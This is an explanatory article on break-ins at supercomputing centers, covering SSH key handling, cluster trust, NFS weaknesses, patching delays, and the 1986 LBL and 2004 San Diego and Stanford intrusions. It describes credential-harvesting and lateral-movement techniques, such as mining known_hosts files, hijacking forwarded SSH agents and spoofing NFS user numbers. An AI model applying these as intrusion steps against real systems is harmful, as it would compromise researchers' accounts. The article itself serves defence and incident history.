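# Intrusions into supercomputing centers and what they mean for AI clusters

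## How researchers log in to a shared supercomputer, and how one stolen login spreads

A supercomputer is a large number of computers joined by a fast network, so that thousands of processors can work on one calculation. Universities, national laboratories and weather services run these machines at high-performance computing (HPC) centers, which serve many scientists over the internet. Intruders have been breaking into research computers of this kind since at least 1986, and in the best-known cases they logged in with a researcher's stolen password or key. They then took over the machine and searched it for other researchers' passwords and keys, some of which let them log in at other centers. Security specialists call this spread from the first machine to others, within a site or between sites, lateral movement. Companies train AI models on clusters with much the same parts, so these intrusions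 are relevant to them too.

### The parts of a cluster

Nearly every supercomputer is a cluster, a collection of separate computers called nodes. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) sort these nodes by function in *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Users enter through a login node, a server open to the internet or to a university network, where they edit files, compile programs and submit jobs. A job is a program plus a request for a number of nodes and hours. The scheduler, which runs on management servers that ordinary users cannot access, queues the jobs and starts each one when enough nodes are free. Jobs run on the compute nodes, which number from a few to tens of thousands and often have graphics processors.

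Every node mounts the same file systems from file servers over the network, so they appear on it as if they were local disks. A researcher therefore finds the same home directory, the folder with his files and settings, on the login node and on each compute node that runs his job. This is convenient, but if an intruder changes a file in that directory from one node, the change appears on all the others.

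An HPC center's service is to let outsiders run their own programs on its servers, which an office network rarely allows. Hundreds of people who have never met run code they wrote themselves on the same machines. Guo and colleagues point out that often only file permissions, and the operating system's enforcement of them, separate one user from another.

Davenport (2026), a mathematician who led the response when intruders reached the University of Bath in May 2020, describes the range of machines researchers use in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*. Bath's cluster had 3,000 processor cores and 400 users, half of them students, at a university with 25,000 computer accounts. About 40 British universities ran machines of that class. Above them were about six regional machines, then one national machine, ARCHER in Edinburgh, with 120,000 cores, and then the largest European systems.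 Researchers start on their local cluster and move to larger ones, and the heaviest users and their research students get accounts on as many machines as they can. The administrators of a national machine therefore serve people whose laptops and home clusters belong to others.

### Passwords, keys and the files around them

Researchers reach a login node with SSH (Secure Shell), the standard protocol and program for logging in to a remote Unix or Linux machine. SSH encrypts the connection, so an eavesdropper on the network cannot read the traffic. But with a password login, the server receives the password in readable form, and anyone who controls the server can record it. So can anyone who controls the machine on which the user types it. If a user logs in to center A and from there to center B, the password for B passes through A.

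SSH key pairs avoid this. The user generates two linked files, keeps the private key, and adds the public key to a file named `authorized_keys` in their home directory on each server they want to use. At login, the client program uses the private key to sign a message tied to that connection, and the server checks the signature against the public key. The private key never crosses the network, and a stolen public key can't be used to log in. But the protection depends on where the user stores the private key, and an intruder who can write to `authorized_keys` can add their own public key, which keeps working after the user changes passwords.

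Centers have mostly encouraged users to log in with keys, and some now require it. *Cybersecurity Training for Users of Remote Computing* (Ponce and van Zon, 2023) describes how SciNet, the University of Toronto's supercomputing center, moved its users to keys. In the second week of October 2021, 38 percent of them logged in with keys. SciNet turned off password logins on 22 January 2022, after months of training and drop-in sessions. Canada's national research computing service lets users upload one public key for several of its systems, which saves effort but also means that one stolen private key can open several machines.

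A passphrase encrypts the private key on disk, so a thief who copies the file can't use it without guessing the passphrase. The program that generates keys prompts for a passphrase, but it accepts an empty one and, as Davenport notes, applies none of the usual checks for strength. Many users leave it empty, some out of impatience and some because they run unattended scripts, such as one that copies data at night, and nobody is there to type the passphrase.

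An administrator cannot fix poor key storage from the server, because the signature the server receives is the same whether the key was encrypted on the user's laptop or left unencrypted in a shared folder. The administrator also does not know which machine the key came from. *Securely accessing remote Linux machines* (Furnass, 2020), written for University of Sheffield users a few days after the May 2020 attacks, gives this limitation as the reason Sheffield stopped accepting keys from outside the campus network on its internet-facing cluster.

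The best published measurement of how many SSH private keys are unprotected is about twenty years old. For *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting*, Schechter, Jung and colleagues (2017, the date of the online copy; the paper goes back to 2004 and 2005) distributed a script that volunteers ran on 173 machines. It found 447 private key files, of which 276, or 61.7 percent, had no passphrase. Volunteers for a security study are not a random sample, and habits may have changed since then. Still, the 2020 intruders appear to have found many unprotected keys, since Furnass reports that they are believed to have got in using unencrypted ones.

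Users who set a passphrase can avoid retyping it by running an SSH agent, a small program that holds the decrypted key in memory and signs login requests with it. Agent forwarding extends this to a second hop. A user who has logged in from his laptop to center A and wants to go on to center B can have A pass B's request back to the agent on the laptop, so the private key is never stored on A. OpenBSD's manual for SSH client settings, *ssh_config*, warns users to enable forwarding with caution. Anyone on A who can bypass file permissions can send his own requests through the same channel. He cannot copy the key, but while the user stays connected he can log in with it wherever it is valid.

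Agent forwarding is off unless a user turns it on, and centers sometimes advise users to do so. *SSH authentication and accessing Apocrita*, a guide Queen Mary University of London wrote in response to the 2020 attacks, tells users to protect each key with a passphrase and keep it off the servers, but its sample settings file turns agent forwarding on. Apocrita requires a password as well as a key, so an intruder could not log in to it with a forwarded agent alone. However, an intruder already on Apocrita could use a forwarded agent to enter other centers that accept the same user's keys without a password.

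OpenBSD's manual describes a safer way to make the second hop, a setting called ProxyJump. The laptop opens its own encrypted connection to B through A, so A relays traffic it cannot read and holds no agent. Schechter and colleagues had built a similar option into their own version of SSH, because they found the existing methods so awkward that users ran the SSH client on the intermediate machine instead.

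To use a stolen credential, an intruder needs to know which machines accept it, and two more files supply that information. The first, `known_hosts`, protects users from impostor servers. SSH records a server's name and public key there on the first connection, and checks on later visits that the key is the same. The file therefore lists every machine the user has visited, in order of first visit. The second, `config`, holds SSH settings that the user has saved as presets. An entry like the one in QMUL's guide gives the server's address, the username there and the key file that opens it, and it may also name the intermediate machine needed to get past a firewall. Davenport calls the two files "the answer to a villain's prayer". A forwarded agent can also help a little, because it will list the keys it holds, often with labels that hint at their purpose.

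The 2004 intruder, who moved through universities, national laboratories and supercomputing centers, used `known_hosts` in this way. Schechter and colleagues report that logs at one site showed SSH connections to the machines listed in the file immediately after he read it. The 2,477 accounts in their survey held entries for 12,035 different addresses, and 5 percent of users accounted for three quarters of them. Nearly half of the accounts listed at least one machine on a distant network. Among machines where the script could read every account, the median listed fourteen distant addresses. Four machines, each with more than 100 users and 1,000 destinations, appeared to be gateways that people used to reach other machines, much like login nodes.

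An attacker who started from a typical machine and followed the lists would find over a hundred machines in the second step and thousands in the third. These counts assume he can break into every server he finds, so they show how well the files map the network but overstate how far he could get with stolen keys alone. A closer guide to his reach with stolen keys is that 36 percent of the addresses came from accounts with an unencrypted private key beside the list.

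OpenSSH, the most widely used version of SSH, has been able to scramble the names in `known_hosts` with a one-way function since March 2005, when its developers added the option in response to a draft of the same paper. The client can still check a name that the user types, but someone reading the file can't see the names. The option is off by default, according to OpenBSD's current manual, although some Linux distributions turn it on. Entries already in the file stay readable until someone converts them. An attacker can still identify scrambled entries by running likely addresses through the same function and comparing the results, which takes fewer than 256 attempts per entry for the machines nearest the victim. Shell histories, which record the commands a user has typed, also contain many of the same names.

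### Trust inside the cluster

An intruder who goes from an ordinary user's account to root, the administrator account with full control of a Unix or Linux machine, gains access to everyone's files and sessions on that machine. On many clusters, he also gains access to other machines. Parallel programs start processes on hundreds of nodes at once, and users don't want to type a password for each. Clusters therefore tend to have flat trust, meaning that machines inside the cluster accept one another without further checks.

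The oldest form of trust between machines is the r-commands, a family of Unix programs from the 1980s that includes `rlogin` and `rsh`. A server kept a list of trusted machines and accepted whatever username they supplied. Users could extend the trust with a `.rhosts` file in their home directories. The Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, read those files to find its next targets, as Schechter and colleagues recall. SSH replaced the r-commands but kept a stronger form of the idea, called host-based authentication. The calling machine proves its identity with a key, and the server then admits the user without proof of the user's own identity. Anyone with root on the calling machine can read its key and pose as any of its users. OpenSSH leaves the method off by default, and cluster administrators turn it on.

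Other clusters get the same effect by giving each user a key pair without a passphrase and storing both keys in the user's home directory, which every node mounts. This leaves an unprotected private key where an intruder will look first. If the user has copied the public key to another center, the private key also gives the intruder a way into that center.

File servers rely on a similar kind of trust. Under the traditional setup of NFS (Network File System, the usual means of sharing home directories), each request carries a user number, and the server applies that user's permissions without checking that the request comes from them. Someone with root access on a client machine can therefore send any number. The usual precaution is root squashing, in which the server treats requests from root (user number 0) as coming from an account with almost no rights. This protects root's files but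 does little for other users, because someone with root access on the client can switch to user 1042 and read that user's files, including their private key. The intruder of 2004 exploited a weakness in NFS to get into other people's accounts. A stricter mode requires a cryptographic ticket from each user, but tickets expire, and a job that starts days after its owner logged out still needs a valid one.

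The large parallel file systems that supply data to compute nodes have the same weakness. Guo and colleagues state that most of these systems rely on the nodes that mount them to enforce access, so a rogue machine able to mount one "will have complete control of all file system data". They advise centers never to mount such a file system outside its own security boundary. Schedulers commonly rely on a single secret that every node holds, and anyone with root on one node can use it to forge requests in any user's name.

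Guo and colleagues conclude from this that root on one compute node may be equivalent to root on every system in the cluster, "depending on configuration", which a center can change. They recommend segmentation, which here means dividing the cluster into several physically separate networks and closing the administration network to ordinary users. Control of a compute node then does not by itself give access to the machines that configure all the others.

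Members of a research group sometimes share one account by passing the password around or by adding several people's public keys to one `authorized_keys` file. Sheffield's rules, as Furnass describes them, count adding several people's keys as account sharing and prohibit it. The logs for a shared account show the username but not which person logged in, and the account is only as secure as the least secure laptop among its users. If an intruder gets in, staff have to ask several people which logins were theirs.

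### Why patches come late

An intruder with an ordinary login needs a way to become root. Doing this through a software flaw or a misconfiguration is called privilege escalation, and Linux vendors regularly publish fixes for flaws that allow it. A laptop needs only a restart to apply the fix, but restarting a cluster would kill its running jobs. The scheduler must first drain the cluster by holding new jobs and waiting for the running ones to end. Bath allowed jobs to run for up to a week, and Davenport puts the time to drain the cluster at a week or more.

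If the jobs on a full machine have between zero and seven days left, spread evenly, waiting for them to finish before patching leaves the average node idle for three and a half days, or about 1 percent of the year. The scheduler can recover some of that time by fitting short jobs into the gaps, but a center that did this for every serious flaw would still lose a noticeable share of its computing time. Bath updated about once a year. Patches may also have to wait for another supplier, because parallel file systems usually load a module into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and a new kernel may need a new module.

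Login nodes run no week-long jobs, so a center can patch them sooner than compute nodes. Bath's newer system has two sets of head nodes, so staff can update one while users work on the other. This helps protect the machines that face the internet, but users also run their own programs on the compute nodes, where a flaw that gives root access stays open until running jobs finish and the center can patch those nodes. It is uncertain whether faster patching would have helped much in the known cases; Davenport thinks the 2020 intruders used a flaw for which no fix yet existed. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) have since adapted 60 of NIST's general security controls to HPC systems, with performance as an explicit constraint.

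### The chain from one center to the next

These intrusions follow a recurring pattern of four steps. An intruder first obtains one login, perhaps from an infected laptop or from a center he already controls. He then escalates to root. Third, he uses root access for credential harvesting, the collection of passwords, keys and tokens for use elsewhere. He can take unencrypted private keys from home directories immediately, and he can copy encrypted ones and attack them with guesses on his own machines. He can use forwarded agents while their owners are connected. He has to wait to capture passwords, usually with a doctored copy of the SSH program that records what people type. Finally, he logs in at the next site with one of these credentials and begins again.

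An intrusion can spread between centers that have no agreement with each other. If one user logs in from center A to center B, and another logs in from B to center C, then a compromise of A can reach C. This is called transitive trust. Ponce and van Zon describe victims whose accounts were used only as "trampolines" for jumps to other systems, without the owners noticing. An intruder may therefore have no interest in a cluster's own data. Bath forbade sensitive data on its machine, but that rule did not protect the next center an intruder might reach.

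Some arithmetic shows why the fourth step so seldom fails. Suppose that root on one cluster exposes N users, and that each of them has, with probability q, a credential that the intruder can use at some other center. A given user then offers no way onward with probability 1 − q. If the users are independent of one another, the chance that all N of them offer none is (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one onward login is

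1 − (1 − q)^N

Bath has 400 users, so N = 400. If q is 0.01, a figure chosen only for illustration, the intruder will hold four usable logins on average. Since 0.99^400 is about 0.018, the intruder has about a 98 percent chance of getting out. With 100 users, that chance is still 63 percent.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that users are independent. Users in one research group follow the same setup instructions and apply to the same outside centers, so they tend to share weaknesses. If the 400 users formed 20 groups of 20, and the members of each group either all had a usable credential or all lacked one, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.99^20, about 18 percent. Actual centers presumably lie somewhere between these figures. Differences between users have the opposite effect. If users are independent but some are more careful than others, the true chance is at least as high as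 the formula gives when q is the average. The survey by Schechter and colleagues suggests that such differences are large.

Better habits alone reduce the intruder's chance of getting in only slowly. With 400 independent users, halving q, the probability that a user has a usable credential elsewhere, to 0.005 still leaves the intruder a chance of about 87 percent. Pushing that below 10 percent would require q to be no more than about one in 3,800. Training is unlikely to achieve that, so centers have looked instead to logins that also require a one-time code, which an intruder cannot store and reuse.

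## Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, 1986: an intruder uses a research lab as a relay

In August 1986 staff at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory (LBL), a California research institute that worked largely for the US Department of Energy, found an intruder on their computers. They chose to watch him instead of shutting him out. Over the next ten months they saw him try to enter about 450 other computers and get into more than 30. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who was managing computers at the laboratory, helped trace him to West Germany and described the case in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988), an article in *Communications of the ACM*.

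LBL had few military contracts and did no classified research, so its files were of little use to a spy. Its network connections were more useful to the intruder because they let him reach ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, and MILNET, the US military's network for unclassified work. He usually logged in at LBL only to connect to other sites, most of them military bases and defense contractors.

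### The accounting error

LBL charged its users for computer time and tracked the charges with an accounting program its staff had written. In August 1986 the books did not balance because someone had created an account without a billing address. Many retellings start instead with a sum of money. Tech Monitor, citing the Washington Post, put it at 75 cents of unclaimed computer time. Stoll's article gives no amount, and Time's *A Bold Raid on Computer Security* also mentions the missing billing address. Both versions may be true, since nobody would have been billed for time used on that account.

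Soon afterwards the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, told LBL that someone at the lab had tried to break into one of the center's computers over MILNET. The staff deleted the account, but then noticed someone with a system manager's rights trying to alter the accounting records. They had no system for detecting intruders, and they found this one through a bookkeeping error and a complaint from outside. Telephone records later showed that his attacks had begun many months earlier.

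The intruder had become system manager, which Unix calls root, through a flaw in Gnu-Emacs, a popular text editor with its own mail system. One part of it, movemail, ran with root's rights no matter who started it, so that it could move messages into other users' directories. But movemail did not stop users from moving files into the area reserved for the operating system. The intruder wrote a short script that would make him system manager if root ran it. He used movemail to replace a utility that the system ran at regular intervals with the script, and waited for the system to run it.

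Stoll stresses that the man used only flaws that other people had already documented. He tried two more at LBL, but the staff had fixed them long before. Stoll describes him as patient and competent, but not especially brilliant.

### Watching him through the printers

LBL could have fixed the flaw and changed every password, but Stoll gives several reasons for not doing so. The laboratory had hundreds of networked computers, and nobody could be sure of finding everything the intruder had left on them. Expelling him would hardly have reduced his access to MILNET, because he had other routes. It would also have prevented the staff from watching what he did and tracing his calls.

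This decision meant that LBL knowingly let a man attack other institutions from its machines. Stoll asks whether that made the laboratory a party to the attacks, perhaps with legal liability, but does not settle it. The staff limited the risk. They or the authorities warned the managers of the computers under attack. An operator could disconnect the intruder if he began to delete files, or add noise to the line to mimic a network fault if he came close to sensitive material.

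To record the intruder, the staff first attached printers and small computers to all the incoming lines. They soon found that he came in through the ports for X.25, the standard that commercial data networks used, and then recorded only those. The equipment copied the signal on the wire, outside the computer he controlled, so he could not detect it even as system manager. Recording software inside the operating system would have slowed the machine and might have alerted him. Other small computers checked the lines for the names of stolen accounts and dialed an operator's pager when one appeared.

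The intruder disconnected when he saw a system manager logged in, and he searched the staff's email for signs that they had noticed him. The staff therefore discussed the case by telephone and sent each other a few false messages for him to find.

### Guessed passwords and found passwords

The printouts show that he tried to get into other computers by using common account names such as "guest", "system" and "field" with default or obvious passwords, which vendors and buyers often left unchanged. About half of the 450 computers were unavailable when he tried them. Of the 220 he could reach, 82 percent rejected his guesses, 5 percent refused connections from LBL, and 8 percent gave away some information about the system without letting him in. He got into the remaining 5 percent, or about 11 machines, and became system manager on roughly four of them.

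He entered more than 30 computers, only about a third of them by guessing default passwords. He presumably reached most of the others with credentials he had found. Once inside a machine, he searched the files for words such as "nuclear" and "norad", and then for passwords to other systems. He often found some, because users stored passwords in files and emailed each other login instructions. This is how he got the passwords and connection details for a Cray supercomputer. Stoll does not say what he did with them.

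Some of the best places to look for passwords were the small computers from which researchers submitted jobs to larger, distant ones. Their command files held readable passwords and instructions for connecting, much like an unencrypted SSH key and a `config` file on later clusters. Because these machines had little computing power, managers often left them unprotected. Stoll notes that random passwords made the problem worse, since users who could not memorize them wrote them into such files.

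The intruder also copied whole password files. Unix kept passwords encrypted, but any user could read the file that held them. He took the files to his own computer, encrypted the words of a dictionary, and compared the results with the entries. Within a week he was back with correct passwords for new accounts. When LBL ran a similar program on its own users, it recovered 20 percent of their passwords. The intruder was therefore already using the essentials of the later four-step chain in 1986, going from one login to root, then to harvested credentials, then to the next site.

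The intruder prepared ways to get back in. On one gateway computer, he created an account with system privileges and left it alone for six months before using it to attack other machines. Elsewhere, he hid programs in the system's software libraries. Almost a year later, those programs made him system manager again, even though the managers had fixed the flaw he first used.

Few of his targets seem to have noticed him, and only five sites contacted LBL about an attempted break-in. In most cases LBL alerted the target, which usually shut him out at once. Stoll remarks that the intruder must have thought almost everyone except LBL had detected him, when the reverse was true.

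Stoll treats the 5 percent as a lower limit for the internet of the time because he assumes military computers were better protected than civilian ones. He compares it with a separate series of about 130 break-ins on SPAN, a NASA network. SPAN connected 700 to 3,000 computers, depending on how one counts, so the success rate there was between 4 and 20 percent.

### Tracing the calls

The first trace led to a telephone port in Oakland, a few miles from the laboratory, that belonged to Tymnet, a commercial data network that customers reached by dialing a local number. With a court order and the telephone company's help, the investigators followed the call to a modem at a defense contractor in McLean, Virginia. The contractor's internal network let any user dial out through its modems. Its telephone bills listed hundreds of short calls across the United States. The intruder had collected lists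 of modem numbers and was trying them one after another, mostly at military bases. Several bases had noticed someone calling in but had not bothered to trace him.

When the contractor restricted its modems, the intruder returned by other routes. Tymnet could now supply the calling machine's full address within seconds, and the addresses pointed to universities in Bremen and Karlsruhe and to a public modem in another German city. At Bremen he had made himself system manager, turned off the accounting, and used the university's links to connect around the world, so Bremen was a relay for him, as LBL was. The university traced him to the city with the public modem, which press reports later named as Hanover.

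The staff had seen earlier clues that he was abroad. He was most active around noon in California, nine in the evening in Germany. His computer took as long to reply as overseas computers usually did, and he sometimes chose German passwords. Stoll admits they gave these clues little weight because they had assumed from the start that he was a student in Berkeley.

The intruder's calls were too short for the German technicians to trace to an individual telephone, so LBL invented files about computers for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's missile defense program. The staff filled them with government jargon and added a mailing list and form letters, which offered more documents by mail from a fictitious secretary. They made the files readable only by the owner and the system manager, and attached an alarm. The intruder found the files and read for more than an hour,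 long enough for the technicians to complete the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to the fictitious secretary and asked for classified documents. The sender lived in Pittsburgh, and the FBI found that he had connections to East European governments, according to *U.S. Scientist Foiled ‘Hackers’ Spy Ring* (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

The trace took nearly a year, and Stoll blames part of the delay on the organizations involved. Technicians and system managers cooperated well across borders. But the police had little interest until LBL could show a financial loss, and no agency had clear responsibility for a case that crossed state, national, military and university boundaries. A common response, he writes, was "That's an interesting problem, but it's not our bailiwick." The FBI became more active once new criminal laws gave it grounds to prosecute. LBL was also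 unprepared. The clock in its local network's connection records was several hours wrong, and nobody knew the file's format.

### The Hanover group

West German police arrested Markus Hess and two other men in March 1989. Stoll had traced Hess, according to Longreads' summary of a Wired profile. The federal prosecutor charged all three with spying for the KGB, the Soviet security service. *3 W. German Hackers Face Charges of Spying for KGB* (Deseret News) describes Hess, 28, and Dirk Brzezinski, 30, as computer experts and Peter Carl, 35, as a former croupier who allegedly dealt with the KGB for them. A fourth member of the group, Karl Koch, helped the police build the case and died in May 1989, which the authorities recorded as a suicide. Stoll's trace was probably not the only reason for the arrests, because Koch and another member had already sought legal help in July 1988, according to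 the timeline in *The KGB Hack* (36C3), slides for a talk at a German hackers' congress.

On 15 February 1990, a court in Celle, near Hanover, found the three men guilty and gave them suspended sentences. Worldcrunch's *What happened to Karl Koch* lists these as two years for Carl, 20 months for Hess and 14 months for Brzezinski. *Hackers Guilty of Selling Codes* (Los Angeles Times) reported the judge as saying that nobody could prove substantial damage to West Germany or its NATO allies.

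Press accounts differ on how much the KGB paid and what it bought. The defendants admitted to receiving about $50,000 from a Soviet agent in East Berlin, according to the European Stars and Stripes (1990). *W. German 'Hackers' Tricked KGB, Paper Says* (Los Angeles Times) describes an earlier West German newspaper report, based on investigators' notes, that put the total at up to $164,000 for largely open information. American reports of the verdict mention military computer codes, but in *Hacker wollten Weltfrieden sichern*, a report on the defendants' testimony, Voges (1990) writes that they offered everything they knew and the KGB paid only for software.

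West German authorities counted at least 40 computers broken into by all three suspects, while Stoll counted "more than 30" that he saw one man enter during ten months, so the figures need not conflict. No one could identify a classified system in either count. The most sensitive material Stoll mentions in his article was a set of unclassified abstracts of US Army plans for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare in central Europe. He told the Los Angeles Times that the intruders had also learned the dates of future satellite launches.

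The intrusion was harmful even though the lab held no secrets. Before LBL detected him, the intruder had entered a computer that controlled a medical experiment in real time, and Stoll believes he could have severely injured a patient. He also unknowingly caused a physics experiment to lose data.

### Closing the door

After the successful traces, LBL began to clean up its systems. Stoll writes that the only sure method was to rebuild every system from its source code, change all passwords overnight and recertify each user. The laboratory considered this impractical because it had more than a thousand users and dozens of computers. Instead, it made passwords expire, deleted expired accounts, abolished shared ones, compared system programs with fresh copies where necessary, and taught users to avoid dictionary words. It did not assign random passwords, because users tended to write them down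 or store them in files.

These measures dealt mainly with password guessing and forgotten accounts. The intruder had also planted Trojan horses, programs disguised as ordinary ones, that recorded passwords as people typed them. A stronger password does not protect against this.

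## TeraGrid, San Diego and Stanford, 2004: stolen passwords across supercomputing centers

In the spring of 2004 an intruder moved through American supercomputing centers with passwords he captured by planting doctored copies of the SSH program. In *Supercomputing Hacks Tread Familiar Path* (Fisher, 2004), Mark Rasch, who had prosecuted the Hanover group, said the sequence was the same as in 1986.

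The attacks became public in April 2004, when several laboratories on TeraGrid reported break-ins. TeraGrid, a project of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), connected supercomputing centers over a fast data network. Its partners included the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois and the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The Kurzweil Library's *Universities, research centers retrench after hacks* (2004) lists both among the victims, along with Stanford University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and eWeek's *Crackers Redux* adds a center in Las Vegas.

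Early accounts disagree about the harm to TeraGrid itself. In *Hackers breach supercomputer centers* (Roberts, 2004), an NSF official said the intruder had entered partner facilities but none of TeraGrid's own systems. A Washington Post story, partly preserved in OODA Loop's *Hackers Strike Advanced Computing Networks*, described several days of disruption on one of the country's largest research networks. Both may be right, since the centers themselves took machines offline to clean them. The Post's two unnamed sources said as many as 20 institutions were affected. In *FBI Major Case 216*, an NCSA case study, Ricker, Barlow and Adams (2008) counted more than a thousand affected sites between August 2003 and March 2005, including machines that belonged to individuals.

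### The first alarm at San Diego

Abe Singer, a researcher in San Diego's security group, described the break-in there in *Tempting Fate*, a February 2005 article in the system administrators' magazine *;login:*. The center ran several hundred machines for several thousand users, most of them at other institutions. It had no firewall, a choice Singer had defended in the same magazine only months before the break-in. He writes that news of break-ins elsewhere began in "December 2004", but he must mean December 2003, because he dates the San Diego attack to the following March, which would otherwise fall after the article was published.

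One morning in late March, Singer received an automatic email about a failed attempt to use sudo from an administrator's account. Sudo lets approved users run commands as root after they type a password. Staff telephoned the administrator, who had not made the attempt. It came from the management host, which staff used to configure all the other machines. Those machines accepted root commands from it over `rsh` without a password.

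Singer worked out the intruder's route from the logs. The intruder had logged in over SSH as an ordinary user, first from an institution that collaborated with San Diego and, within a minute, from a cable modem in the Pacific Northwest. He then tried the same user's login across the center. On one workstation he became root, probably through a flaw in the kernel of Solaris, Sun's version of Unix. Staff had installed a fix, but it had not taken effect because they had not restarted the machine. Singer counts this as the first of six mistakes.

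The intruder chose an administrator who had an account on the management host, used his root access on the workstation to switch to that administrator's account, and logged in to the management host with `rlogin`, which worked because the host trusted the workstation. He still lacked root there. For a short time after a user types a password, sudo runs further commands without requiring it again, and Singer thinks the intruder hoped that the administrator had just used sudo. If the administrator had, the intruder could have run root commands on every machine that the management host controlled.

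San Diego allowed the r-commands only between machines it managed, on networks with no other machines. This made it hard for an outsider to impersonate a trusted machine, but the intruder had root access to one.

The intruder disappeared within minutes of the staff looking at the workstation. He had added his own keys to several users' `authorized_keys` files. He had also edited one user's login script to attack any Solaris machine the user logged in to, but a syntax error kept it from working. Staff rebuilt the workstation, restarted other machines that were waiting for the same fix, and changed the one password they knew he had. Singer also called the collaborating institution, which confirmed a couple of hours later that it had an intruder too.

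### Restarts, a newspaper and a shutdown

A couple of days later, staff found more planted keys and a second machine on which the intruder had gained root access. The first exploit would not have worked there, so he had another. Since both machines ran Solaris 8, staff decided to patch and restart the Solaris 8 machines, which was the second mistake. That weekend he gained root access on a machine running Solaris 9.

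Staff then restarted the machines one at a time. Their third mistake came at midnight, when they left a few machines with special applications for those machines' own administrators to restart. The next morning the intruder got to one of those machines before its administrator did and used it to send a crude message to every address he could find at the center and at the University of California, San Diego.

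The fourth mistake was a spokesman's remark to the press that the intruder had reached a few perimeter systems but not the center's infrastructure. The day after the article appeared, the intruder gained root access on the login node of one of the supercomputers, sent everyone logged in a message that quoted the article, and shut the machine down. He had probably come in through an unpatched file-transfer (FTP) server that staff should not have been running, which Singer counts as the fifth mistake. The supercomputer was due to be retired within weeks, so staff left it off. They also changed the passwords of all of its several thousand users.

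Around the same time, staff at another university found John the Ripper, a program that guesses passwords, running on one of their clusters. It was trying to crack what looked like part of San Diego's password file, and Singer recognized his own encrypted password in it. The intruder was using one victim's processors to crack another's passwords, whereas the LBL intruder in 1986 had cracked stolen passwords on his own computer.

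### The file server

The center was calmer for a while. The intruder still logged in to some ordinary accounts, even after the password changes, and staff tolerated this as long as he did not become root. Then someone at another university called to say he had found what appeared to be a copy of Singer's email inbox, with messages from as late as a couple of weeks after the cleanup. Singer had not logged in from any outside machine, and the logs contained no suspicious login to his account.

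It took a few more weeks to find the cause. Other sites had seen the intruder use an old tool called nfsshell, so Singer's group tried it on their own file server, and it worked. The server ran NFS, which trusts the user number in each request. For this reason, NFS servers commonly accept requests only from network ports below 1024, which only root can open on Unix. An ordinary user then has to go through the operating system, which fills in his real number. San Diego's new file server accepted requests from any port, so anyone with an ordinary account could use nfsshell to claim to be another user and read or write that user's files. This didn't work for root, because the server treated root's requests as coming from an unprivileged user.

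The intruder therefore no longer needed root on any machine. With one stolen login, he could add a key to anyone's `authorized_keys` file and log in as that person. Patching the workstations did not prevent this. Staff made their sixth mistake by assuming that the new file server was immune, as the previous one had been. The fix was to set one kernel parameter, but before staff could do so, the intruder erased a couple of home directories. The center disconnected itself from the internet until it had fixed the server.

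The San Diego Supercomputer Center reported in its *SDSC Statement on Recent Widespread Cyber Attacks* (2004), dated 8 April, that the intruder had had access for four days, that staff had reinstalled all the affected systems, and that there had been "no major interruptions in service". The hole in the file server was almost certainly still open when the center published this.

Singer maintains that the spokesman's remark about infrastructure was true when he made it, but it is hard to be sure. During the first break-in, the intruder ran a program called "n" and then erased it. Singer writes only that staff did not know at the time what it was. If it was nfsshell, the intruder could already write to users' files on the server. By Singer's final count, the intruder became root on eight machines and could alter users' files on one file server.

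### Would a firewall have kept him out?

Singer argued that a firewall would not have helped. It would have had to admit SSH so that users at other institutions could log in, and the intruder came in over SSH as a valid user, often from the same outside machines that the real users logged in from. Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer, had teased Singer about the break-in by email, but when Singer explained what had happened, Ranum replied, "aw crap, transitive trust, gets 'em every time."

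The argument holds for the first login and for nfsshell, which the intruder ran from inside the network, but it is weaker elsewhere. A firewall that allowed only SSH would have hidden the forgotten FTP server from the internet, though not from someone already logged in to another machine at the center. A list of permitted addresses might also have blocked connections from the cable modem. Stanford's security office recommended address limits for machines that could not be patched soon, and thought even loose limits gave some protection. But San Diego's list would have had to include the collaborating institution, from which the intruder had already logged in once.

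Singer credits four existing practices with limiting the damage. The most important was probably the separate password for administrative rights. The intruder sometimes obtained an administrator's login password, but sudo at San Diego required a different one, checked through Kerberos, a central login system. He therefore couldn't gain root through sudo, and his failed attempt on the management host raised the alarm.

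At San Diego, root squashing on the file servers prevented a second way of spreading. A Unix program marked setuid runs with its owner's rights, whoever starts it. If a file server accepts root's requests, an intruder with root on one machine can store a setuid program there that belongs to root, log in to another machine as an ordinary user, and run the program to become root. Singer knew of another site where the intruder had done this.

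The center also copied its logs to a central server, so the intruder could not erase his traces by altering the logs on the machines he controlled. Staff used the copies to explain the first break-in within hours, but could not tell from them how he was reading Singer's mail. Finally, staff could reinstall a machine from a standard template, mostly unattended, in a couple of hours for Solaris and about half an hour for Linux, so they did not have to weigh whether a suspect machine was worth rebuilding. Staff at another site had to rebuild theirs by hand.

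Afterwards San Diego shortened its patch cycle, which had been about a month, and put restarting machines ahead of keeping them running. It also began requiring a one-time code from a token on its critical machines, which only administrators use. Singer thought tokens were too expensive for everyone else. Academic centers later revisited that judgment.

### Stanford's warning

Stanford's computing service, ITSS, published a bulletin on 10 April, while the attacks were still going on. *Multiple UNIX compromises on campus* (2004) described intrusions on numerous Linux and Solaris machines and concluded that the attacker was deliberately choosing academic and high-performance computing sites. When he could not become root because a machine was up to date, he usually ran the password cracker John the Ripper on it instead. This slowed the machine, and users' complaints helped staff find him. Many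 systems also display the time of the last login, and some users noticed one they did not remember.

The doctored SSH program at Stanford captured private keys and their passphrases as well as passwords, and sent them to a destination the attacker chose. Stanford ITSS still recommended keys or Kerberos, but warned that neither would keep an account safe on a machine with a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's presence and activity.

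One of his rootkits, SucKIT, hid any file whose name ended in certain letters. Staff could test for it by creating a file with such a name and listing the directory. If the file was missing, the machine needed rebuilding. They could not rely on a clean result from detection programs, so Stanford ITSS advised owners to disconnect any compromised machine from the network and reinstall it completely.

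In a sample from the login records, the attacker tried two accounts that staff had already disabled, then a third that worked, all within nineteen seconds. He had enough credentials in reserve that, at this stage, disabling the accounts known to be stolen only delayed him.

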